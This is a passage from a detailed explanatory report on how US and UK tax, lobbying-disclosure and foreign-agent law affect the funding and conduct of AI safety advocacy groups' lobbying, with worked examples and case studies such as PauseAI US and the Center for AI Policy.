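A charity must stay out of election campaigns. Its 501(c)(4) affiliate may fund a super PAC, but none of the charity's money may go toward it, even as a loan. In 2020 the IRS went further in a private ruling, finding that a charity had broken the rules because a company it wholly owned had set up a political committee. The ruling is not a precedent, and Schadler and Ratliff think it conflicts with established law, but a cautious charity would still want its affiliate to have a more independent board before the affiliate started funding campaigns.

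### One organization or two

Fei and Gorovitz, who advise nonprofits at a law firm, write that charities very often find they can do all the lobbying they need under the 501(h) limit if they use the exceptions carefully. They would consider a 501(c)(4) for a charity that needs to lobby more or wants to take part in elections, or for a new group whose main function is lobbying. They base this on their own practice and give no figures, and clients of a specialist law firm may be better than most charities at keeping within the exceptions.

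The argument is convincing for a small volunteer group. A group that spends $80,000 a year and has made the 501(h) election can spend up to $16,000 of that on lobbying without paying tax. A lobby day for sixty people who pay their own fares might cost it $10,000. It could spend up to $24,000 on lobbying every year without losing its exemption, though at that level it would owe $2,000 a year in tax. A second organization, with its own board, accounts and annual return, would probably cost more than that to run. Fei and Gorovitz expect few charities to choose to pay the tax, because it uses up charitable money, but the affiliate's paperwork would use up charitable money too.

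The 501(h) election does not help a small group whose main goal can be achieved only through legislation. Such a group probably shouldn't be a charity, but it can be a 501(c)(4) without an affiliated charity. If its money comes from small donors who don't claim deductions, it loses little by not being a charity.

Whether a large charity needs an affiliated 501(c)(4) depends on how much it wants to lobby. A charity that spends $20 million a year can spend up to $1 million of that on lobbying, which is plenty for research, testimony and a yearly lobby day. If it wants to spend $3 million a year on lobbying, it needs an affiliate, because it would lose its tax exemption if it kept exceeding the limit by that much. If the charity does no other lobbying, it can grant the affiliate up to $1 million a year. The affiliate must raise the other $2 million from donors willing to forgo a tax deduction.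 A separate board and a second set of accounts are minor expenses for an organization of that size.

The hardest case is a charity that wants to lobby more than its limit allows but has only a few employees. Fei and Gorovitz find that the expense of an affiliate and the constant work of keeping it separate deter many such charities, so they accept the limit and lobby less than they would like. Fei and Gorovitz propose letting a charity open a separate bank account for lobbying, which tax law would treat as a 501(c)(4). The account would not need its own board or name, gifts to it would not be deductible, and it could not be used for election campaigning.

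Fei and Gorovitz support the idea by comparing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Regan*, the Court thought it "not unduly burdensome" for a charity to set up a second organization. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it called the rules for running a political fund "onerous", although such a fund can be little more than a bank account. The comparison weakens the Court's assurance in *Regan* that charities can easily lobby through an affiliate, though Fei and Gorovitz do not conclude that the lobbying limit is unconstitutional. They thought their proposal had little chance of becoming law soon.

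## Who may pay for lobbying: foundations, fiscal sponsors and individual donors

An organization that may lobby still needs donors who can legally fund the lobbying. A private foundation owes tax if it pays for lobbying directly, but it can support a charity that lobbies. Under some grant terms, the charity may spend the foundation's money on a lobby day. Individuals may pay for any lobbying, but they can deduct only gifts to charities.

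### The tax on private foundations

Section 4945 of the tax code taxes private foundations on what they spend on lobbying. According to the IRS, the foundation owes 20 percent of the amount, and a further 100 percent if it does not correct the spending in time. A manager who knowingly and willfully agreed to the spending, without reasonable cause, owes 5 percent, up to $10,000. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50 percent, up to $20,000.

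A foundation that spends $100,000 on its own campaign for an AI bill owes $20,000 in tax, and another $100,000 if it does nothing to correct the violation. A manager who knowingly approved the campaign owes $5,000. Foundations cannot make the 501(h) election, so they have no tax-free allowance for lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz conclude that the law effectively bans foundations from lobbying.

The ban covers only lobbying in the legal sense, which is nearly the same for a foundation as for a charity that has made the election. The IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter to a charity that foundations have similar exceptions, such as the one for balanced research, though the letter is general information and nobody may rely on it as a ruling. The definition of legislation is also the same, so a foundation could probably pay for an entire lobby day on which volunteers asked only for a treaty that the US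 government had not begun to negotiate.

### General support

The simplest way for a foundation to support a charity that lobbies is to make a general support grant, which funds the charity's work as a whole. The foundation owes no tax on the grant unless it earmarks the money for lobbying by oral or written agreement with the charity. In an example in the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity that has received such a grant tells the foundation that it lobbies a state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

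This protection can apply even when a foundation knows that a charity has exceeded its lobbying limit in some earlier years. In another example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a foundation gives $200,000 to such a charity, which then lobbies so much that it loses its exemption. The foundation owes no tax because it did not earmark the grant or control the charity, and the charity still had its exemption when it received the money.

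Many foundations nevertheless forbid grantees to lobby with their money. The IRS letter says that a foundation needs such a clause only in grants to organizations that are not public charities. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls the clause "unnecessarily restrictive" in a grant to a public charity. Because of the clause, an AI safety charity may have to find other money for its lobby day even when a foundation pays for most of its budget.

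### Project grants

A foundation that funds one project rather than the whole charity can use a different exception. Its grants to the project in a given year may total up to the amount the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying work that year, as long as no grant is earmarked for lobbying.

The hypothetical charity's $35,000 lobby day, all of it lobbying, might be part of a $200,000 project on AI testing, with the other $165,000 paying for research and general briefings. A foundation could then give the project up to $165,000 without owing tax.

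| Foundation's grant to the project | Taxable amount | Tax at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000, not earmarked | $0 | $0 |
| $165,000, not earmarked | $0 | $0 |
| $200,000, not earmarked | $35,000 | $7,000 |
| $150,000, of which $10,000 must go to the lobby day | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The foundation does not have to trace its money afterward. If it gives $150,000 and the charity spends some of that on travel grants for the lobby day, the foundation still owes no tax on the grant, provided it had no reason to doubt the charity's budget when it made the grant.

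The ceiling also applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could give $100,000 each and cover the whole project, including the lobby day, without either owing tax. The IRS letter says that a foundation need not consider the project's other funding, even if the only other funders the charity mentions are foundations. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) adds that no foundation may be a project's sole funder.

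However, a foundation cannot use this exception to fund a project that consists only of a lobby day. The project's whole budget is for lobbying, so the largest untaxed grant is zero. The charity needs either a general support grant or a grant for a larger project that includes the day.

A charity that lobbies far more than it budgeted puts its later grants at risk. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation promises $40,000 a year to a project with an annual budget of $100,000, half of it for lobbying. The charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation owes no tax for that year, but once it knows about the overspending, it can no longer rely on the budget. If it pays the second $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the payment is taxable.

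None of this allows a foundation to pay for a 501(c)(4) organization's lobbying. A foundation may fund the organization's other work, such as a study of AI testing, only if it follows a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Alliance for Justice's *How to Fund a 501(c)(4)* (2021) explains that the foundation must usually look into the organization beforehand, sign an agreement that rules out using the grant for lobbying, obtain reports on the spending and report the grant to the IRS. Such a grant can still free up the organization's other money for lobbying, but many foundations fund only charities to avoid the extra work.

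### Donor-advised funds and employer matching

Many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account managed by a public charity. Donors take their tax deduction when they pay money in, and later recommend which organizations should receive it. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) explains that, under section 4966 of the tax code, the charity owes a 20 percent tax if it pays the money to a non-charity without exercising expenditure responsibility.

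The law therefore leaves a narrow way to fund a 501(c)(4) from such an account, but the managing charity might not offer it. Fidelity Charitable's *Recommending a grant* lists non-charitable organizations as ineligible and rules out grants for lobbying, so a donor who put $1 million into an account there in 2025 cannot now send it to a 501(c)(4).

*Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) found that donor-advised funds support charities that lobby or have political affiliates at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other giving.

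Employers that match their staff's donations often exclude 501(c)(4)s as well. For a small donor, losing the match can matter more than losing the tax deduction. If an employer matches gifts to charities in full but excludes 501(c)(4)s, a $1,000 donation provides $2,000 to a charity but only $1,000 to a 501(c)(4).

### Fiscal sponsorship

A new group that needs money before it has charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and oversees money for the group's work. Donors legally give to the sponsor, so they can deduct their gifts. But because the sponsor pays for the work, the project's lobbying spending counts toward the sponsor's limit. When a public charity makes a grant to another charity, the IRS likewise counts any money earmarked for lobbying toward the grantmaking charity's limit.

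Sharing a limit disadvantages groups that lobby a lot. Suppose a sponsor that has made the 501(h) election hosts ten projects, each spending $300,000 a year. As separate charities that had all made the election, each could spend $60,000 on lobbying, or $600,000 in total. Under the sponsor, their combined spending is $3 million, so the limit is $300,000, or $30,000 per project. If two of them lobby heavily, the others may have to stop lobbying, because all ten lose their exemption if the sponsor loses it.

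According to Alliance for Justice, a foundation can fund a fiscally sponsored project with a project grant but not with a general support grant. The foundation must therefore see a budget that separates the project's lobbying from its other spending.

PauseAI US used this arrangement in 2024. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, sponsored it while it applied for its own charitable status, and took 5 percent of donations in return. PauseAI US's fundraising page listed salaries of $260,000 a year, operating costs of about $24,000 and events costing up to $15,000. A charity with that budget that had made the election could spend about $60,000 a year on lobbying. Under Manifund, PauseAI US had no lobbying allowance of its own, although its organizing director was lobbying on Capitol Hill and it planned at least two lobbying events in the first half of 2025.

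The fundraiser raised $100,000. One donor gave a bitcoin and estimated that giving through Manifund made the gift about 32 percent larger, partly by avoiding British capital gains tax. PauseAI US later received its own 501(c)(3) status and ended the sponsorship, partly to save the fee.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, had earlier been an individual grantee of Manifund. Manifund could pay for Elmore's advocacy as long as lobbying did not become a substantial part of what it funded. But its standard contract limited grantees to 501(c)(3) activities, so Manifund had to draw up a different one for Elmore. Elmore says many funders of this kind restrict their grants more tightly than the law does. A standard contract can block a grant for lobbying before anyone checks whether it would fit within the funder's legal limit.

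### What a gift costs the donor

Tax changes that took effect in 2026 made charitable deductions slightly less valuable to high earners. Bloomberg Government's *Do Tax Rules Still Favor Charity Over Social Welfare Donations?* (2025) describes two of these changes. Donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income. People who pay the top tax rate of 37 percent now save only about 35 cents for each dollar they deduct.

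Consider a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gift to the charity | $1,000,000 |
| Part that is not deductible (0.5% of $5 million) | $25,000 |
| Part that is deductible | $975,000 |
| Tax saved at 35% | $341,250 |
| **Cost to the donor** | **$658,750** |

A $658,750 gift to a 501(c)(4) would cost this donor the same as the gift to the charity, but the charity would receive about 1.5 times as much. The donor should therefore choose the 501(c)(4) only if a dollar there does at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

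The calculation assumes the donor already itemizes. Someone with no other deductions would save a little less, because they would have to give up the standard deduction ($31,500 for a married couple in 2025) to claim the gift. The calculation also leaves out state taxes, which can make the charity's advantage larger, and gifts of shares, which need a separate calculation.

The advantage disappears for some wealthy donors. An engineer at an AI company who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 a year saves nothing by choosing a charity, because 0.5 percent of $3 million is $15,000. But the rule applies to the year's total giving, so if the same engineer already gives $100,000 to other charities, giving another $15,000 to a charity saves $5,250 in tax.

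Most taxpayers claim the standard deduction, and until 2026 they generally saved no tax by giving to charity. They can now deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple. A single donor who pays tax at 22 percent and gives $500 saves $110. A single donor who has already given $1,000 to charities that year can give the next $1,000 to a 501(c)(4) without losing any tax savings.

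### Why AI safety lobbying is short of money

Some AI safety donors argued in 2026 that individuals like them should move their giving from research charities to 501(c)(4)s. They said research was well funded. FAR.AI, a research charity, had raised more than $30 million from several funders, and MATS, which trains researchers, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. Lobbying groups, they argued, were short of money and individuals were best placed to help, because most foundations, donor-advised funds and matching programs cannot or will not support 501(c)(4)s, and Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation.

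Michael Dickens, who donates to AI safety advocacy, replied that advocacy charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade are short of money too. Dickens said this was because large funders, with a few exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, dislike advocacy about extinction risk. Dickens accepted that 501(c)(4)s have a legal disadvantage but did not think it obviously explained much.

The foundation rules support Dickens's view that the law is not the main obstacle. If it were, advocacy charities should be much better off than 501(c)(4)s, since foundations can give them general support that they can use for lobbying. Yet PauseAI US reported in late 2024 that its fundraising had fallen short and it had money only until the end of the year. It did not yet have its own charitable status, but its donors could already deduct gifts made through Manifund. Large funders can also support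 a 501(c)(4) when they want to. In August 2024, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3 million in general support to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4).

The most detailed evidence comes from the Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall of 2025. It needed about $1.6 million a year, but in May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it had $150,000 left, and it closed soon afterward.

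According to Green-Lowe, several donors each gave at least $100,000 in 2024 after a half-hour call. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others turned the group down. Some told Green-Lowe that they saw better opportunities or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding.

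The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) in both years, so its legal form cannot explain why its funding stopped. But that form did make the funding crisis harder to resolve. One donor had pledged money to a partner charity that the group was setting up, but the IRS had not yet approved the charity. Manifund was willing to pass on at least $50,000 if donors gave that much. It was unsure whether it could handle the $400,000 the group hoped for, because as a charity it could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4)s.

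It is harder to tell whether funders disliked advocacy or just this group. A former employee wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong roles, and lost two founding members over disagreements about direction. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee came to think these failings mattered more than they had first seemed. But the employee also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and estimated that only about 2.5 percent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. Both accounts come from people who worked there and report the funders' reasons secondhand. They are good evidence against a purely legal explanation, but weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general.

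Some groups' finances have improved since then. A commenter on *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* believed the AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress, had funding for most of 2026. PauseAI US was still small. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to the group, gave a projected budget of $440,000 and a goal of raising $1 million in 2026.

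The largest change is the $80 million that Public First Action raised, which its 501(c)(4) status did not prevent. A small 501(c)(4) that wants to hold a lobby day cannot count on gifts on that scale, and the foundations that might otherwise support it are not allowed to pay for its lobbying.

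## US lobbying registration, public filings and enforcement

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 may require an organization that pays for a lobby day to report it to Congress. The Act applies to charities, 501(c)(4) organizations and companies. Registering does not affect an organization's tax exemption.

### Who has to register with Congress

The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by an employer or client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official, such as a member of Congress or a member's staff, about legislation, federal policy or certain other matters. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the planning and research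 behind them.

An organization that employs a lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a calendar quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These figures took effect in January 2025, and the next inflation adjustment is due on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) describes the dollar thresholds as low and the test for being a lobbyist as relatively high, so for many groups the 20 percent test will determine whether they must register.

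Unpaid volunteers do not need to register, because the definition requires pay, but even a small payment could change that. The test counts only the time a person works for one client, so someone whose only work for a charity is its lobby day may spend nearly all of that time lobbying. A volunteer who accepted a $200 stipend and spoke at two Senate offices would probably meet all three conditions. Reimbursing a train fare looks safer, though the guidance does not cover it.

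### A lobby day under the disclosure law

The hypothetical charity with two full-time employees spends $29,000 on direct lobbying for its lobby day and $6,000 on advertising. Each employee works about 500 hours a quarter. If they share the event's 240 staff hours equally, each spends 24 percent of their working time that quarter on it. If each also speaks at two meetings, both are lobbyists, and the charity must register because it has spent more than $16,000.

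The charity would not have to register if its employees booked the appointments and trained the volunteers but left the meetings to the volunteers. A request for a meeting is not a lobbying contact. In one example in the guidance, a lawyer who spends 25 percent of the time on lobbying activities but makes no lobbying contacts is not a lobbyist. A small group can therefore hold a large lobby day without registering, as long as no paid employee makes more than one lobbying contact.

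It is less clear how much of the $29,000 counts toward the threshold. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025), a fact sheet from Alliance for Justice, excludes efforts to encourage activism by the general public, and the charity could argue that training volunteers is such an effort. But under the official guidance, organizations should include the cost of "fly-ins", events that bring people to Washington to lobby, so a cautious charity would count the whole amount. It could leave out the $6,000 of advertising because the disclosure law does not cover grassroots lobbying.

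A charity must register within 45 days of an employee's second lobbying contact, or earlier if it hired the employee to make such contacts. If both employees first spoke to two Senate offices on April 13, 2026, the charity had until May 28 to register, and its first quarterly report was due on July 20.

If a national group has separately incorporated chapters, these tests apply to each chapter individually, but the tax rules can make affiliated charities share a single lobbying limit.

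The Clerk and the Secretary review filings and ask for corrections, but only the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. An organization that knowingly breaks it may face a civil fine of up to $200,000. Someone who does so corruptly may go to prison for up to five years.

### What the reports to Congress show

Each quarterly report must list the organization's lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted, and describe the specific issues. A charity that lobbied for the AI Risk Evaluation Act would have to explain what the bill concerns, not just give its number. The charity rounds spending of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so the lobby day would appear as $30,000, without the volunteers' names.

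It usually does not name donors either. A registered group must identify another organization that gives more than $5,000 toward its lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning or supervising that lobbying. Donating or attending a general meeting does not count as active participation. The group would have to name a funder that sits on the committee that chooses which bills to support, but not one that only gives money.

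Twice a year, the organization and each of its lobbyists must also report certain political contributions and certify that they have followed Congress's rules on gifts and travel. A charity must file even though it cannot give to candidates. Its lobbyists may donate their own money but must report donations of $200 or more to a federal candidate in the half-year.

### Why the tax and disclosure figures differ

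The disclosure law covers much more contact with federal agencies than the tax rules do. If a charity asks the Commerce Department for stricter AI rules, the request does not count toward its 501(h) limit, but it is a lobbying contact under the disclosure law if it goes to a covered official. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, senior agency officials and many political appointees. A request submitted as a public comment on a proposed rule is not a lobbying contact.

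The disclosure law also covers requests about any "policy or position" of the US government. A paid employee who asks a senator to support a treaty that is not yet under negotiation is therefore probably making a lobbying contact, even though the request does not count toward the 501(h) limit.

Congress lets charities that have made the 501(h) election use their tax figures in reports under the disclosure law, so that they need not keep two sets of figures. A charity that chooses this method must use it for the whole calendar year and report its full tax figure, including grassroots and state lobbying, which the disclosure law would otherwise leave out. It uses the tax definition to decide which contacts with the executive branch count as lobbying, but the disclosure law's definition for contacts with Congress.

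Suppose the charity also spends $25,000 in the same quarter on meetings with senior Commerce Department officials about AI rules, and $8,000 lobbying for a state bill.

| Spending in the quarter | Disclosure-law method | Tax method |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby day, direct lobbying: $29,000 | $29,000 | $29,000 |
| Advertising for the lobby day: $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Commerce Department meetings: $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
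| State bill: $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| **Total** | **$54,000** | **$43,000** |
| **Amount on the report** | **$50,000** | **$40,000** |

The tax method gives the lower figure here because the charity spends more on lobbying federal agencies than on grassroots and state lobbying. A charity with a large public campaign would get a higher figure from the tax method. Political Law Briefing suggests that groups worried about reporting high totals should track their spending under both definitions.

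The choice can also determine whether a charity must register, because electing charities may use their tax figures for the $16,000 threshold. A charity that held a lobby day only for a treaty not yet under negotiation could have no lobbying expenditures under the tax rules, and so appear to fall below the threshold even if its employees spoke at every meeting. The guidance has no example of such a case, so a charity should get legal advice before relying on this interpretation.

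### Lobby days in state capitols

The federal law does not cover state lobbying, so a lobby day at a statehouse falls under that state's rules. California and New York both have rules that can apply to an organization even if none of its employees spends a fifth of their time on lobbying.

California's Political Reform Act generally requires a quarterly report from an organization that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or agency action, even if it employs no lobbyist. Spending to urge other people to contact officials counts too. Under New York's Lobbying Act, an organization generally has to register once it expects its lobbying pay and expenses to exceed $5,000 in a year. If the hypothetical charity held its $29,000 event in Sacramento or Albany, it would be well over either threshold.

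### When a foreign-based group must register as an agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a foreign organization as well as a government. The Act covers people who act at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, and people whose activities a foreign principal largely finances or directs. Political activities include trying to influence US officials or the public on government policy.

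A group that receives foreign money is an agent only if it also carries out political activities for the foreign principal or in its interests. An American charity with a British donor is therefore in a different position from an American office that takes instructions from London. If a British AI safety group recruited Americans for a lobby day in Washington and told them what to ask for, it would have to consider whether the organizers, and perhaps the volunteers, were acting as its agents.

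Many agents of foreign organizations are exempt from FARA if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. According to the guidance, Congress meant FARA to cover lobbying for foreign governments and political parties, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act to cover other foreign lobbying. An agent who mainly serves a foreign government cannot use the exemption. The guidance describes the exemption in terms of commercial entities, so a foreign nonprofit would need advice on whether it applies.

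In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent the Justice Department a letter asking about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that researches AI policy. He wrote that GovAI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited its comments to federal agencies, its appearance at a Senate forum on AI, its staff's lobbying in Washington and a San Francisco conference it was hosting with the UK government's AI Safety Institute. He also described GovAI's American branch as a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office.

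The letter is unclear about who the agent was supposed to be. Cruz called GovAI the "principal of a foreign agent", but FARA requires the agent to register, not the principal. The law firm Wiley, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took the argument to be that foreign interests controlled the American branch, which fits the Act better. The evidence that GovAI was working for the British government was weak, since holding a conference and doing research together do not show that one partner directs the other.

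Cruz had a stronger case for rejecting the exemption for scholarly work. That exemption covers people who do only academic, scientific or similar work, and Cruz cited Justice Department advice from 2023 that any political activity rules it out. An AI safety institute that publishes research and also lobbies could not rely on it.

A GovAI spokesperson told FedScoop, for its article *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, that the organization was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. No later action by the department or registration by GovAI appears to have become public. GovAI continued its work and, in its *Annual Report 2025*, called 2025 its most productive research year yet.

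In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Justice Department prosecutors to concentrate on cases resembling "more traditional espionage", according to Mondaq's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws*. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a review of 2025 by the law firm Saul Ewing, identifies weaker enforcement as the year's theme.

Some in Congress, by contrast, want stricter rules. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, another Wiley alert, describes a hearing at which witnesses called for stronger enforcement against nonprofits, and a 2025 bill that would make some tax-exempt groups register if they receive money from a "foreign country of concern". According to the law firm Covington, Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma passed their own foreign-agent laws in 2025, so a foreign group planning a lobby day in Austin has to check both state and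 federal rules.

### What Schedule C reveals

Charities also report their lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990, the public annual return that tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS. The required information depends on whether the charity has made the 501(h) election.

A charity that has made the 501(h) election reports its spending on direct and grassroots lobbying, and its limit for each, on Schedule C of Form 990. The form generally also covers the three previous years, so a reader can work out how close the charity is to losing its exemption. The charity does not have to list on the form which bills it supported or whom its volunteers met.

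Other charities that lobby must answer yes-or-no questions about topics including volunteers, advertisements, direct contact with lawmakers and rallies. They give dollar amounts for most of these and describe the activities in detail. Readers can therefore learn more about what these charities did, but cannot compare their spending with a fixed limit because none applies.

Schedule C may show much less about a 501(c)(4) organization's lobbying. The organization has to report its total lobbying spending only if it collects membership dues or similar payments, and there are several exemptions. One covers groups that receive more than 90 percent of their dues from people who each paid $143 or less in 2025. For a 501(c)(4) funded by small donors, reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act may be the only public record of its lobbying spending. But if it gives money to super PACs, it must list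 each recipient and amount on Schedule C.

These returns also appear late. A charity that uses the calendar year will not normally report a lobby day held in April 2026 until it files that year's return in 2027.

### Complaints and audits

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS by submitting Form 13909. Tax confidentiality law generally prevents the agency from telling the complainant what action it took. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* that IRS officials were using help from whistleblowers to improve compliance among exempt groups.

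*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026) describes how an IRS inquiry can develop. The IRS may begin with a compliance check, reviewing a charity's returns and checking whether its work matches its exempt status. If it finds a problem, it may open an audit, examine the books and question officers and staff. Breaking the lobbying limits can also lead to an audit. Afterward, the IRS may revoke the charity's exemption or reclassify it as a private foundation. The charity can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

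A charity may face a separate criminal investigation if it makes false statements to the IRS or obstructs an inquiry. A charity that has overspent on lobbying is therefore much safer reporting the excess and paying the tax.

MultiState, a company that helps organizations comply with lobbying laws, advises charities to keep timesheets with codes for lobbying, calendars of meetings with lawmakers, receipts and a copy of the 501(h) election form. Charities without the election also need records of what their volunteers did, such as a list of who attended a lobby day and for how long.

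The IRS does not seem to publish a count of charities that have lost their exemption for lobbying. Marquez describes audits and criminal investigations of nonprofits as relatively rare, and the best-known court decisions on excessive lobbying date from the 1970s or earlier. This suggests that revocations for lobbying are uncommon, but there would be little public record of a charity that gave up its status without contesting the loss.

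Senator Cruz later became chairman of the Commerce Committee and opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the forum had used federal grant money to promote state AI laws. Cruz objected to the source of the money, while the GovAI letter was about foreign influence, and neither inquiry concerned the tax limits on lobbying.

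### The 2026 dispute over IRS scrutiny

On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. According to the paper, people close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were preparing a "blueprint" for possible revocations, and officials wanted to finish much of the work before the November midterm elections.

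Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock responded in a September 2 letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), asking the Treasury and the IRS to hand over the blueprint and identify the officials involved by September 15. They also cited section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The senators said their concerns depended on whether the report was accurate.

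Before the report appeared, IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano had denied any political targeting. At a House hearing in March, Representative Lloyd Doggett asked him to promise that the agency would not open audits or revoke exemptions for political reasons. Bisignano replied "100%," according to *Doggett and Sewell Introduce PROOF Act* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026). He also told senators that President Trump's attacks on opponents had "no influence" on the IRS. These statements do not address the later report about the Treasury. Doggett's office adds that Bessent had publicly confirmed months earlier that officials were compiling a list of groups.

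The Trump administration presents its wider plans as a matter of transparency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in more openness, but that Democrats doubt the administration will apply it fairly. Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026) reports that the Treasury has also previewed new reporting rules, which it says will help detect fraud and abuse. Some of these rules concern fiscal sponsorship, so they could affect AI safety projects that raise money through another charity. CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions* describes another proposal, which would add leaders' convictions to Form 990.

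Doggett and Representative Terri Sewell, both Democrats, introduced the PROOF Act on September 3. Many protections for nonprofits under audit exist only in the IRS's internal manual, which the agency can change by memo. The bill would write them into law. The IRS would have to give written notice and a legal basis for each examination, hold a closing conference and allow at least 30 days for a protest. It could revoke an exemption only if the evidence in its record supported the decision.

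A narrower proposal has support from both parties. In July the Senate Finance Committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill on IRS procedures that includes an amendment by Warnock and Republican James Lankford. *Senate Finance Committee Advances Bipartisan Tax Bill*, from Pennsylvania's association of nonprofits (PANO), explains that charities' right to appeal a revocation of tax-exempt status within the IRS is currently set by regulation. The amendment would put that right into the statute, so the IRS could not remove it by changing its rules.

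None of this changes how much a charity may lobby. According to Doggett's office, the reported plan relies on an executive order about nonprofits with a "substantial illegal purpose", which is a separate ground for losing an exemption. The senators' letter does not name any AI safety group as a target.

Still, politically motivated enforcement would be a greater danger to charities under the substantial-part test than to those that have made the 501(h) election. MultiState warns that the IRS's view of what is substantial could change from one commissioner to the next. A charity that has made the election can use its accounts to answer an accusation of excessive lobbying, but the election would not help if the IRS claimed that the charity's main goal could be achieved only through legislation.

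## UK charity law: political activity allowed, political purposes not

In England and Wales, an organization's charitable status depends on its purpose, and hardly at all on how much it lobbies. A charity may hold a lobby day to ask Parliament for a law on AI, provided the law would help it achieve its charitable purposes. But an organization that exists to get the law passed cannot be a charity, even if it spends very little on lobbying.

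The regulator, the Charity Commission, sets out the rule mainly in *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (CC9). CC9 defines a political purpose as furthering a party's interests, or securing or opposing a change in the law or in the policies or decisions of public bodies, at home or abroad. It defines political activity as working for such a change in support of a charitable purpose, and says this must not become the charity's "continuing and sole activity".

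Campaigning does not count as political activity if it presses the authorities to follow or enforce existing laws, or presses a private company to change its behavior. A charity could therefore spend years urging AI companies to publish their safety tests without engaging in political activity, as long as the campaign served the charity's purposes.

### How judges made the rule

The rule against political purposes began as an aside by Lord Parker, one of the judges in *Bowman v Secular Society* (1917). In that case the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld a man's gift of the rest of his estate to a company that promoted secularism. Parker thought that if the company had held the money on trust for its aims, the trust would have failed, because aims such as disestablishing the Church were political. Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity* quotes his explanation that everyone may promote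 a change in the law, but a court "has no means of judging" whether the change would benefit the public. A purpose must benefit the public to be charitable, so a court could not accept changing the law as a charitable purpose.

The House of Lords based a decision on Parker's remark thirty years later, in *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947). The society wanted to replace the 1876 act regulating experiments on live animals with a complete ban. It claimed a charity's exemption from income tax on £2,876 of investment income, relying on an 1895 decision that had treated anti-vivisection societies as charities.

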